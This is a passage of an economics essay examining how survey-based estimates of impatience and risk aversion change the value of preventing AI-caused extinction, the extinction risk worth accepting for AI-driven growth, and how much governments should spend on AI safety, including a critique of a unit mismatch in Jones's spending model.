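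Growiec and Prettner also offer the paradox as an explanation of why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. They derive it from theory but present no evidence that people become less willing to pay for prevention when they learn of a higher risk. Someone saving for retirement might sensibly save less on hearing that the extinction hazard has risen, because they cannot change it alone. But a government can change it, so the same person, like Marglin's savers, could spend their pension early and still vote for a large AI safety budget.

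## How risk aversion changes the value of averting an AI catastrophe

Impatience (ρ) only reduces the weight of later outcomes. The other parameter, η, sets how much people dislike risk, how much less a dollar matters once everyone is richer, and how much more a loss matters when it falls on the poor. Its effect on the value of averting an AI catastrophe therefore depends on what the catastrophe is compared with. A higher η makes sudden poverty look worse, hardly changes the value of preventing extinction when nothing else is at stake, and makes a gamble on AI-driven growth much less attractive. For such a gamble, it matters most whether η is above or below 1, and the Global Preference Survey includes countries on both sides of 1.

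### A catastrophe with survivors

Suppose a catastrophe kills nobody but halves everyone's consumption. To express one year of this loss in years' worth of consumption, divide the lost wellbeing by the wellbeing that one more dollar brings, then by consumption:

[u(c) − u(c/2)] / [c × u′(c)] = (2^(η−1) − 1) / (η − 1), or ln 2 when η = 1

The table gives the result for several values of η, and for a loss of 90% instead of half. The columns for a catastrophe 50 years away use a ρ of zero and growth of 1.3% a year, and give the loss in years of today's consumption.

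| η | Half lost now | Half lost in 50 years | 90% lost now | 90% lost in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (South Africa) | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1.75 (mean of 76 countries) | 0.91 | 0.56 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 4 (about Portugal's value) | 2.33 | 0.33 | 333 | 47 |

If consumption halves now, the welfare loss is nearly five times as large with an η of 4 as with an η of zero. If it halves in 50 years, the welfare loss is smaller with an η of 4, because people will by then be almost twice as rich and a high η gives less weight to losses when people are richer. A 90% loss of consumption would leave people so poor that the welfare loss is larger with an η of 4 even after 50 years of growth.

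The distribution of the loss matters too. Suppose half the population loses 90% of its consumption and the other half loses 10%, so that the average loss is still 50%. With an η of 1.75, each year of this is equivalent to losing 3.1 years' worth of consumption, compared with 0.91 if everyone loses half. With an η of zero, the two cases are equally bad.

High values of η give strange results for severe losses. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. By that standard, losing 90% of one's consumption is slightly worse than death if η is 1.75, and more than 50 times worse than death if η is 4. Few people would agree that it is 50 times worse, regardless of how they answered a survey question about €300.

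### Why the threshold is 1

When a catastrophe kills everyone, η matters much less. Economists estimate the value of a year of life from what people pay for safety, so the loss in the first year is about six years' worth of consumption whatever η is. η affects only how much better later lives would have been. At the average country's ρ, with annual growth of 1.3% and an annual extinction hazard of 0.1%, an endless future is worth about 41 times as much as a year of life today if η is 1, and 40 times as much if η is 2.

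The choice is different if the AI that might kill everyone might also make them very rich. Jones asks how much extinction risk society should accept for faster growth, using this utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η), or ū + ln(c) when η = 1

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. If η is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so utility can never exceed ū. Jones sets ū so that a year of life at today's average American consumption is worth six times that consumption. With an η of 2, utility is 6 today and cannot rise above 7, so even infinite wealth would improve life by at most a sixth. With an η of 3, the ceiling is 6.5.

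If η is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling. With an η of exactly 1, each doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to utility, however rich people already are. A large enough fortune can then compensate for almost any risk of death.

### How much risk growth could justify

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year society uses it. Society should keep using it until the value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, or 10 in this case. People have more to lose as they get richer, so this multiple rises, and it reaches 10 much sooner when η is high.

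With an η of 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times as rich but carry a 33% chance of extinction. With an η of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. With an η of 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, when the total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start in any of the three cases, because a year of life is already worth six times consumption and the ratio of growth to risk is only 5.

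Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. The model also assumes that consumption stops growing when the AI is off, which exaggerates what society would give up by stopping. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) allows for 2% growth without AI and finds that society should use the AI for less time, in one case 15 years instead of 37.

Jones's second model includes that 2% growth and treats the danger as a single gamble when society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. The last two rows assume that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

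| What AI brings if it goes well | η just above 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10%, half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With an η of 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth, because both bring people close to the upper limit on utility from consumption. A lower death rate makes a much bigger difference, because extra years of life don't lose their value as people get richer.

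Growiec and Prettner ask the same question in their model of AI takeover, where growth rises from 1.75% to 30%. The table gives the highest tolerable chance of immediate extinction. Its last two columns, calculated from their formulas, show the value of a year of life that their assumptions imply and the tolerable risk they would have found with Jones's value of six.

| η | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% | Implied value of a year of life (× consumption) | Tolerable risk at ρ = 3% if that value is 6 |
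|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

(One sentence of the paper gives the tolerable risk for an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 3% as 0.0028%, but this is a misprint for 0.28%.)

The fall in tolerable risk from 45% to 0.001% is much steeper than anything in Jones's results, mostly because Growiec and Prettner assume that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which also inflated their willingness-to-pay figures. At that level, a person with an η of 2 already has 99.998% of the highest possible wellbeing and can gain almost nothing from growth. The same assumption makes a year of life worth 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American. People pay for safety at a far lower rate. With a realistic value of life, the tolerable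 risk still falls as η rises, but from 59% to 8%. Their case for extreme caution therefore depends more on how they measure subsistence than on risk aversion.

They also find that society would accept certain extinction if it came late enough. With a ρ of 3% and growth of 30%, extinction would have to come at least 42 years after the takeover if η is 1, 196 years if η is 1.5 and 379 years if η is 2. In another version, the yearly hazard rises with consumption towards a maximum. Society would accept a maximum hazard of about 1.7% a year if η is 1, but less than 0.01% if η is 1.5. These results also depend on the assumption about subsistence.

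### When patient people accept more risk

People who care about the future might be expected to take fewer chances with it. But in the first row of the table, the most patient people accept an 88% chance of extinction and the least patient only 34%. With an η of 1, the tolerable risk is

(30% − 1.75%) / (30% + ρ × ln C₀)

where C₀ is the same multiple of subsistence, about 47,000. As ρ approaches zero, the tolerable risk rises to 94%. A faster-growing economy pulls further ahead of a slower one every year, and with no ceiling on wellbeing, the gap eventually outweighs everything else for someone patient enough to count it.

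Growiec and Prettner describe this as a general result, but in most of their figures for an η above 1, patient people accept less risk. Ordinary growth would also bring people close to the ceiling eventually, so AI would only get them there sooner. Patient people mind that wait less than impatient people do, and they mind losing a very long future more.

Patience therefore favours caution if η is above 1, just as it does when preventing extinction is the only thing at stake. If η is 1, patience favours gambling instead.

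### Applying the survey's values

In the main calibration by Dong and colleagues, 11 of the 76 countries have an η below 1. To see what this implies, suppose that AI would bring infinite consumption at once, but no longer lives. Jones's formula for the highest tolerable risk when η is above 1 can be written as

1 / (1 + 6(η − 1)) × d / (d + (η − 1)g)

where d is ρ plus the extinction hazard from other causes and g is growth without AI. The table uses a hazard of 0.1%, growth of 2% and a constant population. It also applies Jones's American value of life everywhere, so that only preferences differ. No growth rate, however high, could justify a greater risk than the one shown.

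| Source of preferences | ρ | η | Highest tolerable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2.25% | 0.00 | any risk short of certainty |
| Nigeria | 3.18% | 0.66 | any risk short of certainty |
| United Kingdom | 0.53% | 1.63 | 7% |
| China | 1.02% | 1.83 | 7% |
| Brazil | 3.39% | 2.49 | 5% |
| India | 2.85% | 2.56 | 5% |
| Nicaragua | 4.66% | 3.34 | 3% |
| United States | 0.00% | 1.44 | 3% |
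| Portugal | 3.58% | 4.05 | 2% |
| Mean of 76 countries, main version | 2.51% | 1.75 | 11% |
| Mean, population-weighted matching | 3.34% | 2.97 | 4% |
| Mean, published national rates | 1.07% | 1.42 | 17% |
| Mean, Europe and North America only | 2.81% | 0.79 | any risk short of certainty |

For the listed countries with an η above 1, the answers are close together, at 2% to 7%. In this calibration, the answer is 3% for both the United States and Nicaragua, because Americans are patient enough to wait for ordinary growth and Nicaraguans gain little from extra wealth.

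The choice of calibration matters more than most of the differences between countries. All four calibrations use the same survey answers, but the average person in the world would accept a risk of 4%, 11%, 17% or almost 100%, depending on the calibration. Changing η from 0.79 to 1.75 has a moderate effect on carbon prices, but for AI risk it determines whether a government should take almost any gamble or reject one with a 12% chance of killing everyone.

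The survey cannot establish whether η is above or below 1. The threshold at 1 arises only from how the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer, and l'Haridon and Vieider's experiments suggest that small gambles may contain almost no information about this. Some South Africans preferred a draw for €300 to a certain €160, but this does not imply that they would accept a 90% chance of extinction in return for great wealth.

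Averaging the risks that people would tolerate makes the problem worse. The 28% of respondents with an η of zero would alone raise a government's average to 28%, even if everyone else refused any risk. Extreme answers therefore push the average towards gambling with the future, rather than towards protecting it as they do in carbon pricing. A majority vote would avoid this because people with an η of zero are a minority.

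In Jones's model, poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI, because they have more to gain from growth. With an η of 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. That person should be willing to use the AI with a 2% yearly risk, at least for a while, although the average American should not. Jones also thinks the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, according to an article by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies, who may in practice decide for everyone.

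However, the model fails for very poor people. With an η of 2, it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average. The average income in the poorest group of countries in Dong and colleagues' study is $3,600, and there is no reason to think that people there would rather be dead. A calculation for the whole world would need a separate estimate of how much poor people value their lives, which the Global Preference Survey doesn't provide.

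### If AI also makes people live longer

Halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk to more than 25% even with an η of 3. If η is so high that extra wealth is worthless, only the longer lives add value. In Jones's model, the value of the future is then inversely proportional to ρ minus the birth rate plus the death rate. AI lowers this sum from 2% to 1.5%, so the highest tolerable risk is 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%, and greater risk aversion about money cannot bring it lower.

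Impatience lowers the tolerable risk. If births and deaths both start at 1% a year, the sum is ρ and the minimum tolerable risk is 0.5%/ρ, which is 20% at the average country's ρ and 11% at Nicaragua's. For anyone with a ρ below 0.5%, any risk short of certainty is worth taking under the model, because a lower death rate with an unchanged birth rate makes the population grow forever. Jones shows that the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on endless growth. If the same number of people are born each year and they live twice as long, a planner with no impatience who adds up everyone's wellbeing should still accept a risk of up to 50%.

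These results assume that society must either accept the risk now or give up the medical benefits forever. If safety research can reduce the danger, or if medicine can advance without the dangerous AI, waiting may be better than both. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, but notes that many people would disagree and would therefore be more cautious.

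### People now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch an AI far more capable than humans, counting only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without better medicine. People have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about another 1,400 years. If the only options are now or never, launching increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

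Bostrom discounts future years of life at 1.5%, 3% and 5%. Applying the formulas to the survey's values of ρ gives the results below. The waiting times assume that an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk and that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| ρ | Highest tolerable risk, now or never | Best wait, if later life is no better | Best wait, if later life is twice as good |
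|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (United States) | 97% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 2.51% (mean of 76 countries) | 48% | 11.0 years | 7.0 years |
| 4.66% (Nicaragua) | 34% | 12.3 years | 5.8 years |

Impatience cuts the tolerable risk by half or more, because most of the extra 1,360 years are too far away to count for much. It also lengthens the wait before launch if AI only makes lives longer. But if AI makes life twice as good, impatient people should wait less, because they want that better life soon. A more impatient global sample could therefore favour an earlier or a later launch, depending on how much AI would improve life.

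Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, but over years of life rather than money. People may value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries. Bostrom takes values of 0.15 to 0.35 for the strength of this effect from health economics. Although their scale is like that of η, these values cannot be compared with the survey's η, because someone can be cautious with money and still want a very long life, or the reverse. At the average country's ρ, the middle value of 0.26 lowers the highest tolerable risk from 48% to 39%. It also leads to somewhat longer waits in Bostrom's timing models.

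After adding uneven safety progress and safety tests to his analysis, Bostrom tentatively advises developing the technology quickly, then possibly pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out future generations, whom many people now alive care about. He also criticises Bostrom for counting people's wellbeing instead of their preferences. If people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, Häggström expects most would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom also says nothing about consent, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone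 builds such an AI.

Bostrom states that the paper covers only one moral perspective and doesn't by itself support any policy. This fairly answers the first objection, but it also means that the high tolerable risks are not a recommendation to society. Very patient people give future generations the most weight, so leaving those generations out changes the answer most for them.

Häggström offers no survey evidence about what people would accept, but the objection about consent doesn't depend on it, because a planner who calculates that a 48% risk is in people's interests still hasn't asked for their consent.

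### Separating risk from time

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their model uses one number for both people's willingness to shift consumption over time and humanity's willingness to risk extinction, though the two may be unrelated. Economists have developed models that separate them.

The best known comes from Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, who published it in 1989. In their model, η still determines how much growth reduces the weight of later consumption, but a second parameter, γ, measures risk aversion. People replace an uncertain future value V with the certain value they would find equally good:

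[E(V^(1−γ))]^(1/(1−γ))

If γ equals η, the model is the standard one. If γ is higher, people can be very cautious about risk without discounting later, richer generations more heavily. A γ above η can also explain why risky investments earn so much more than safe ones. *Prescriptivism, risk aversion, and intertemporal substitution in climate economics* notes that separating the two parameters sometimes lowers market-based discount rates almost to the level of ethically based ones.

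In this model, if extinction has a value of zero and γ is below 1, a probability p of extinction multiplies the value of the future by (1 − p)^(1/(1−γ)). A 1% risk then reduces the value by 2% if γ is 0.5 and by nearly 10% if γ is 0.9. If γ is 1 or more, any risk of extinction reduces the value to zero. An analyst who used the average country's 1.75 as γ would conclude that society should give up everything to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. To avoid this, the model needs an explicit assumption about how much better life is than death, such as Jones's ū.

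Antoine Bommier, Bruno Lanz and Stéphane Zuber took a different approach in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (2015). They assumed that people dislike risk to the total wellbeing of the whole future, W, and not just to consumption in a given year. One way to write this is to maximise the expected value of

(1 − e^(−kW)) / k

where a higher k means more risk aversion. Bommier and colleagues showed that such preferences can fit the same saving behaviour as the standard model and still recommend a much stricter climate policy when pollution might cause a collapse.

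For the gamble on AI, this formula removes the threshold at η = 1. Its value cannot exceed 1/k, even if η is low and wealth has no limit, so the highest tolerable extinction risk is e^(−kW), where W is the wellbeing of the future without AI. That risk is 37% if kW is 1 and 5% if kW is 3. Risk aversion of this kind also raises the value of removing a small extinction risk, by a factor of 1.7 if kW is 1 and 6.4 if kW is 3. In the standard model, η has almost no effect on that value. The Global Preference Survey contains no information about k, which concerns gambles with the entire future.

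Evidence on whether risk-averse people want more protection comes from a survey on climate policy. Cameron and Gerdes, in *Discounting versus risk aversion*, used answers from about 2,000 people recruited by college instructors in the United States and Canada. Respondents chose between taking lottery winnings as a lump sum or in yearly payments, and between safe and risky ways to invest an inheritance. They also voted on costly programmes to prevent climate change. Cameron and Gerdes estimated each person's discount rate and risk aversion from the lottery and inheritance choices, then used the estimates to explain the votes.

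More patient people were willing to pay more, as the Ramsey rule predicts. More risk-averse people were also willing to pay more, although the Ramsey rule implies that in a growing economy, a higher η reduces what people will pay to prevent future harm. We would expect this if people see climate policy partly as insurance. But Cameron and Gerdes's statistical model allows risk aversion to affect only how much people mind the cost, not how they weigh uncertain damage, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

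The sample was not representative, and Cameron lists the paper as unpublished, with its revision suspended. At the sample's average preferences, which correspond to an η of about 0.85 and a discount rate of 5.3%, the median estimate was $329 a month. For people with no risk aversion and a discount rate of 5%, it was $284, and the two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Lowering that discount rate to 2% raised the estimate to $501, so impatience made much more difference than risk aversion. The sample's η is also below 1, and well below the 1.44 that Dong and colleagues assign to the United States.

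## How much spending on AI risk the global parameters would support

How much to spend on averting a catastrophe depends on both the value of averting it and how much risk each dollar removes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years to reduce a 1% risk of extinction. Substituting preferences from the Global Preference Survey changes this to between 10% and 19%. But the calculation appears to measure income in decades and the value of life in years. With consistent units, a 1% risk justifies no spending by the United States alone under any of these preferences. If every country contributed, it would justify spending roughly 0.6% to 2.1% of income.

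### Jones's calculation

Jones imagines a society that faces a single extinction risk at the end of a ten-year period. It should spend on safety until one more dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety that the dollar would buy:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Here x is spending, δ(x) is the risk that remains, β is the discount factor for ten years, and V is the wellbeing that people will enjoy afterwards if they survive. The condition can be rearranged as

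s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income spent on safety. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is in years of consumption. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and an elasticity of 0.01, society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

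To get a fuller answer, Jones specifies how spending reduces the risk. Half of the 1% risk will remain whatever society spends. A full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total to 0.75%. The best level of spending then satisfies

e^(αx) = α × 0.005 × βV × (1 − x)^η

where 0.005 is the removable risk and α is 10 × ln 2, or 6.93. Jones discounts at about 1% a year, which makes β 0.90, and sets η at 2. The average American has 40 years left to live but will have only 30 after the ten-year period, so V falls from 180 to 135. The equation becomes e^(6.93x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)², and both sides are about 3 when x is 0.158.

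Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with risks from 0% to 2% and wide ranges for the other inputs. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs, spending was zero because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. None of these figures accounts for future generations. As a precedent, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

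### Changing only the preferences

The next table solves the same equation with values of ρ and η from Dong and colleagues and leaves everything else as it was.

| Preferences | ρ | η | Ten-year discount factor | Spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2.25% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 19.1 |
| United States | 0.00% | 1.44 | 1.00 | 18.1 |
| China | 1.02% | 1.83 | 0.90 | 16.1 |
| Jones | 1% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 15.8 |
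| Mean of 76 countries | 2.51% | 1.75 | 0.78 | 14.7 |
| India | 2.85% | 2.56 | 0.76 | 13.0 |
| Portugal | 3.58% | 4.05 | 0.70 | 10.6 |
| Nicaragua | 4.66% | 3.34 | 0.63 | 10.4 |

For the 76-country mean, the discount factor is 1/1.0251^10 = 0.78. The equation is then e^(6.93x) = 3.65 × (1 − x)^1.75, and its solution is x = 14.7%.

A higher η lowers spending here because it makes each extra cut in consumption hurt more. South Africans would therefore spend the most, although they are less patient than Americans. Impatience has a modest effect because the danger is only ten years away.

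Changing the other inputs usually matters more. Apart from the last row, these results are Jones's own.

| Input | Low value | Spending | High value | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
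| Preferences | Nicaragua | 10.4% | United States | 18.1% |

Spending is below the 15.8% baseline at both ends of the third row, because it is not worth spending much when money achieves little, and society needs to spend less when money achieves a lot.

These results use a value of $10 million per life, regardless of how impatient people are. This is appropriate for a country where economists have measured that value, because what people pay for safety already reflects their impatience. The alternative is to fix the value of one year of life at 4.5 years of consumption (180 divided by 40) and discount later years according to people's impatience. Spending then falls to 10.7% of GDP with the average country's ρ and η and to 4.5% with Nicaragua's, but stays at 18.1% for the United States.

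### Years and decades

The 15.8% conflicts with another figure in the same March 2025 draft. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% of GDP a year over ten years. Yet the draft recommends spending 15.8% a year, which would remove only two-thirds of that risk.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. A footnote sets one year's GDP at x = 1/10, so an income of 1 must mean ten years' income. But the value of life is still measured in single years of consumption, at 180, when on the same scale it should be 18, or 13.5 after the adjustment for age. Jones's introduction correctly spreads a willingness to pay of $100,000 over 10 to 20 years to get 5% to 10% of income a year, but the model leaves out that step.

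With 13.5 in place of 135, the first dollar spent on a 1% risk brings a benefit of 47 cents at the American ρ, 37 cents at the average country's and 30 cents at Nicaragua's. The best level of spending is therefore zero. It becomes positive only when

risk > 1 / (6.93 × 0.5 × β × 13.5)

which gives 2.1%, 2.7% and 3.4% for the three values of ρ. η has no effect on this threshold, because before any spending nobody has yet given up consumption. The next table gives spending for higher risks.

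| Extinction risk | Jones's ρ and η | United States | Mean of 76 countries | Nicaragua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 5% | 8.3% | 10.1% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 18.1% | 14.7% | 10.4% |

The last row repeats the original answers for a 1% risk, because overvaluing a life tenfold has the same effect as overstating the risk tenfold. Large budgets can therefore still be justified, but only if the risk is large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the survey did not limit the risk to a single decade. At a risk of 3%, whether any spending is justified depends on preferences.

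The same correction lowers average optimal spending across Jones's simulations from 8.1% to roughly 0.5% of GDP. Some spending would be optimal in about one run in six, instead of two in three.

Neither of the two economists who discussed the paper raises the problem. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts the framework but questions whether its value of life fits extinction. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, compares the rough estimate of about $1,000 per person with the model's nearly $14,000 (16% of $86,000), but questions only the assumed elasticity. The date on Lashkari's slides must be wrong, since they discuss the 2025 draft. In August 2025, Jones presented the same calibration and results. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, still reported an average of slightly more than 8%. The abstract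 of Jones's published chapter also keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

An estimate of zero spending is too low if some safety measures are cheap, because even the first dollar has a limited effect in Jones's formula. The simpler condition has a constant elasticity of 0.01, which makes the first dollars extremely effective. With consistent units, it gives 0.01 × 1% × 18 = 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year. In his August slides, Jones calls spending one-third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, "straightforward to justify".

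A year's US GDP is about $31 trillion, so the model assumes that spending this much would cut the risk by only a quarter. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI company and finds a larger reduction in risk from a far smaller sacrifice. The company diverts computing power from its customers to safety research, and the customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. Like Jones's results, these are based on assumptions rather than measurements, in this case assumptions about how safety knowledge reduces danger.

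We can also test a budget without assuming any formula. If the average American life will be worth $7.5 million in ten years, cutting the risk to 340 million people by 0.01 percentage points is worth $255 billion at the American ρ, $199 billion at the average country's and $162 billion at Nicaragua's. To break even, a $100 billion programme would need to cut the risk by 0.004, 0.005 or 0.006 percentage points, respectively. The required cut varies by a factor of about 1.6 across these preferences, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what safety research can achieve.

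### Lives in poorer countries

The calculations so far combine global preferences with an American value of a statistical life, but poorer people can pay less for safety. The income elasticity of this value measures how strongly it depends on income. With an elasticity of 1, the value is a tenth as large for someone with a tenth of the income. Lashkari cites research, including work by Viscusi and Masterman, for elasticities between 0.5 and 1. Chevalier reports that European GDP per person and European estimates of the value of a life are both about half the American level, which fits an elasticity of 1.

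The table applies this to a country where people consume $5,600 a year, a tenth as much as Americans. It uses the 76-country mean preferences and consistent units, and adds a third case in which the value of a life falls faster than income. The calculations assume that the country pays alone and that a given share of its income reduces the risk as much as the same share of American income would.

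| Elasticity | Value of a life | In years of consumption | Risk at which spending begins | Spending at a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.2 million | 570 | 0.9% | 19.7% of income |
| 1 | $1 million | 180 | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 1.5 | $320,000 | 57 | 8.7% | 0 |

With an elasticity of 1, rich and poor countries should spend the same share of income, so a country with a tenth of the income per person would spend a tenth as much per person. With an elasticity below 1, poor countries should spend a larger share, because a life there is worth more years of consumption. Changing the elasticity makes a bigger difference than replacing American preferences with Nicaraguan ones.

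The income elasticity of the value of life is also evidence about η. In the standard model, it equals η plus a small term, 1 divided by the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Lashkari uses this to infer an η between 0.3 and 0.8, well below the 76-country mean of 1.75. If η were 1.75, people with half the American income would value their lives at about a quarter of the American figure, not half. These estimates come from what people pay for safety, which is more relevant to catastrophic risk than lotteries for €300. With η below 1, as they suggest, Jones's earlier model of AI and growth implies that almost any gamble is worth taking for enough wealth. But countries also differ in life expectancy and access to credit, so comparing them may not isolate η.

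Cutting the extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points today is worth $340 billion to Americans if each life is valued at $10 million. Applying the same value to each of the world's 8 billion people gives $8 trillion. If the value of a life is instead proportional to income, and the United States has about a quarter of world output, the world total is about $1.4 trillion.

The last method gives most of the weight back to rich countries. In Dong and colleagues' grouping, the richest countries and China have about a third of the people but 57% of the income, and their average ρ is 0.44%. Weighting the four groups by income instead of population lowers the average ρ from 2.3% to 1.7%. A global calculation can therefore count everyone's preferences equally but still give most of the weight to richer, more patient people when it converts lives into dollars.

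### Who pays and who counts

An AI that causes extinction would kill people everywhere, so no country can keep the benefits of prevention to itself, as Chevalier points out. Countries can therefore share the cost too. If they all spent the same percentage of their income, the total would be about four times what the United States could raise at that percentage, and each percentage point would buy about four times as much safety.

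The table shows the lowest risk that justifies any spending. It uses consistent units and values a life at 180 years of consumption everywhere. The middle column adds future generations to the American calculation, assuming a constant population and an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year from other causes.

| ρ | United States pays, living people only | United States pays, future generations too | All countries pay, living people only |
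|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (United States) | 2.1% | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| 2.51% (mean of 76 countries) | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 4.66% (Nicaragua) | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

A 1% risk is enough to justify some spending in every row of the last column. At that risk, shared spending would be 2.1% of income with American preferences, 1.3% (about $1.6 trillion a year worldwide) with the 76-country mean, and 0.6% with Nicaragua's. If only living people count, sharing the cost matters more than whose preferences the calculation uses. If future generations count too, the threshold at the average country's ρ is more than 20 times the threshold at the American ρ.

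Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention counts only people now alive and relies on the average American having a 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years. Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together they give a risk of at least 17%, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion, each person's chance of dying in one within a decade is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%.

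If a life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk would be worth $100,000 to each American. Removing a tenth of it would be worth $3.4 trillion to the country, or about 1.1% of GDP a year for ten years. The argument depends on finding measures that would achieve this reduction for less. Shulman and Thornley list several measures against pandemics, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and ways to detect engineered pathogens. AI accounts for more than half of the total risk in their estimate, but a good return on vaccines does not show that spending on AI safety would have a similar return.

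They also claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that gave future generations overwhelming importance. In Jones's model, this is plausible for the average country, where counting future generations lowers the threshold from 2.7% to 1.5%. It is much less plausible when ρ is zero, where the threshold falls from 2.1% to 0.06%. The claim could still hold if a few cheap measures remove most of the risk and further spending achieves little.

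For projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend only what living people are willing to pay. They want longtermists to accept the limits that cost-benefit analysis sets in politics, and to persuade the public to pay more.

### What governments spend

Actual spending is far below these amounts. Growiec and Prettner put spending on AI safety and alignment research at close to zero percent of world GDP, which is tiny even compared with what the AI industry spends on its own research. In their model, a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid the risk, even using the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger. Their assumption about subsistence inflates that figure, which also assumes the whole risk is removed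 and ignores how little each dollar might achieve.

Chevalier looks for evidence in asteroid defence, where a government has paid to reduce a risk of extinction. The United States has spent roughly $3 billion on it, by a generous estimate. Chevalier guesses that this halved a risk of 2.4 in a million per year, which would reduce the risk over ten years by 12 in a million. Dividing the cost by the expected number of American lives saved gives about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation.

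The true figure is probably higher. Chevalier's risk includes asteroids large enough to destroy a city, and the calculation treats any that lands in the United States as killing the whole population. Excluding these asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still only a sixth of Jones's.

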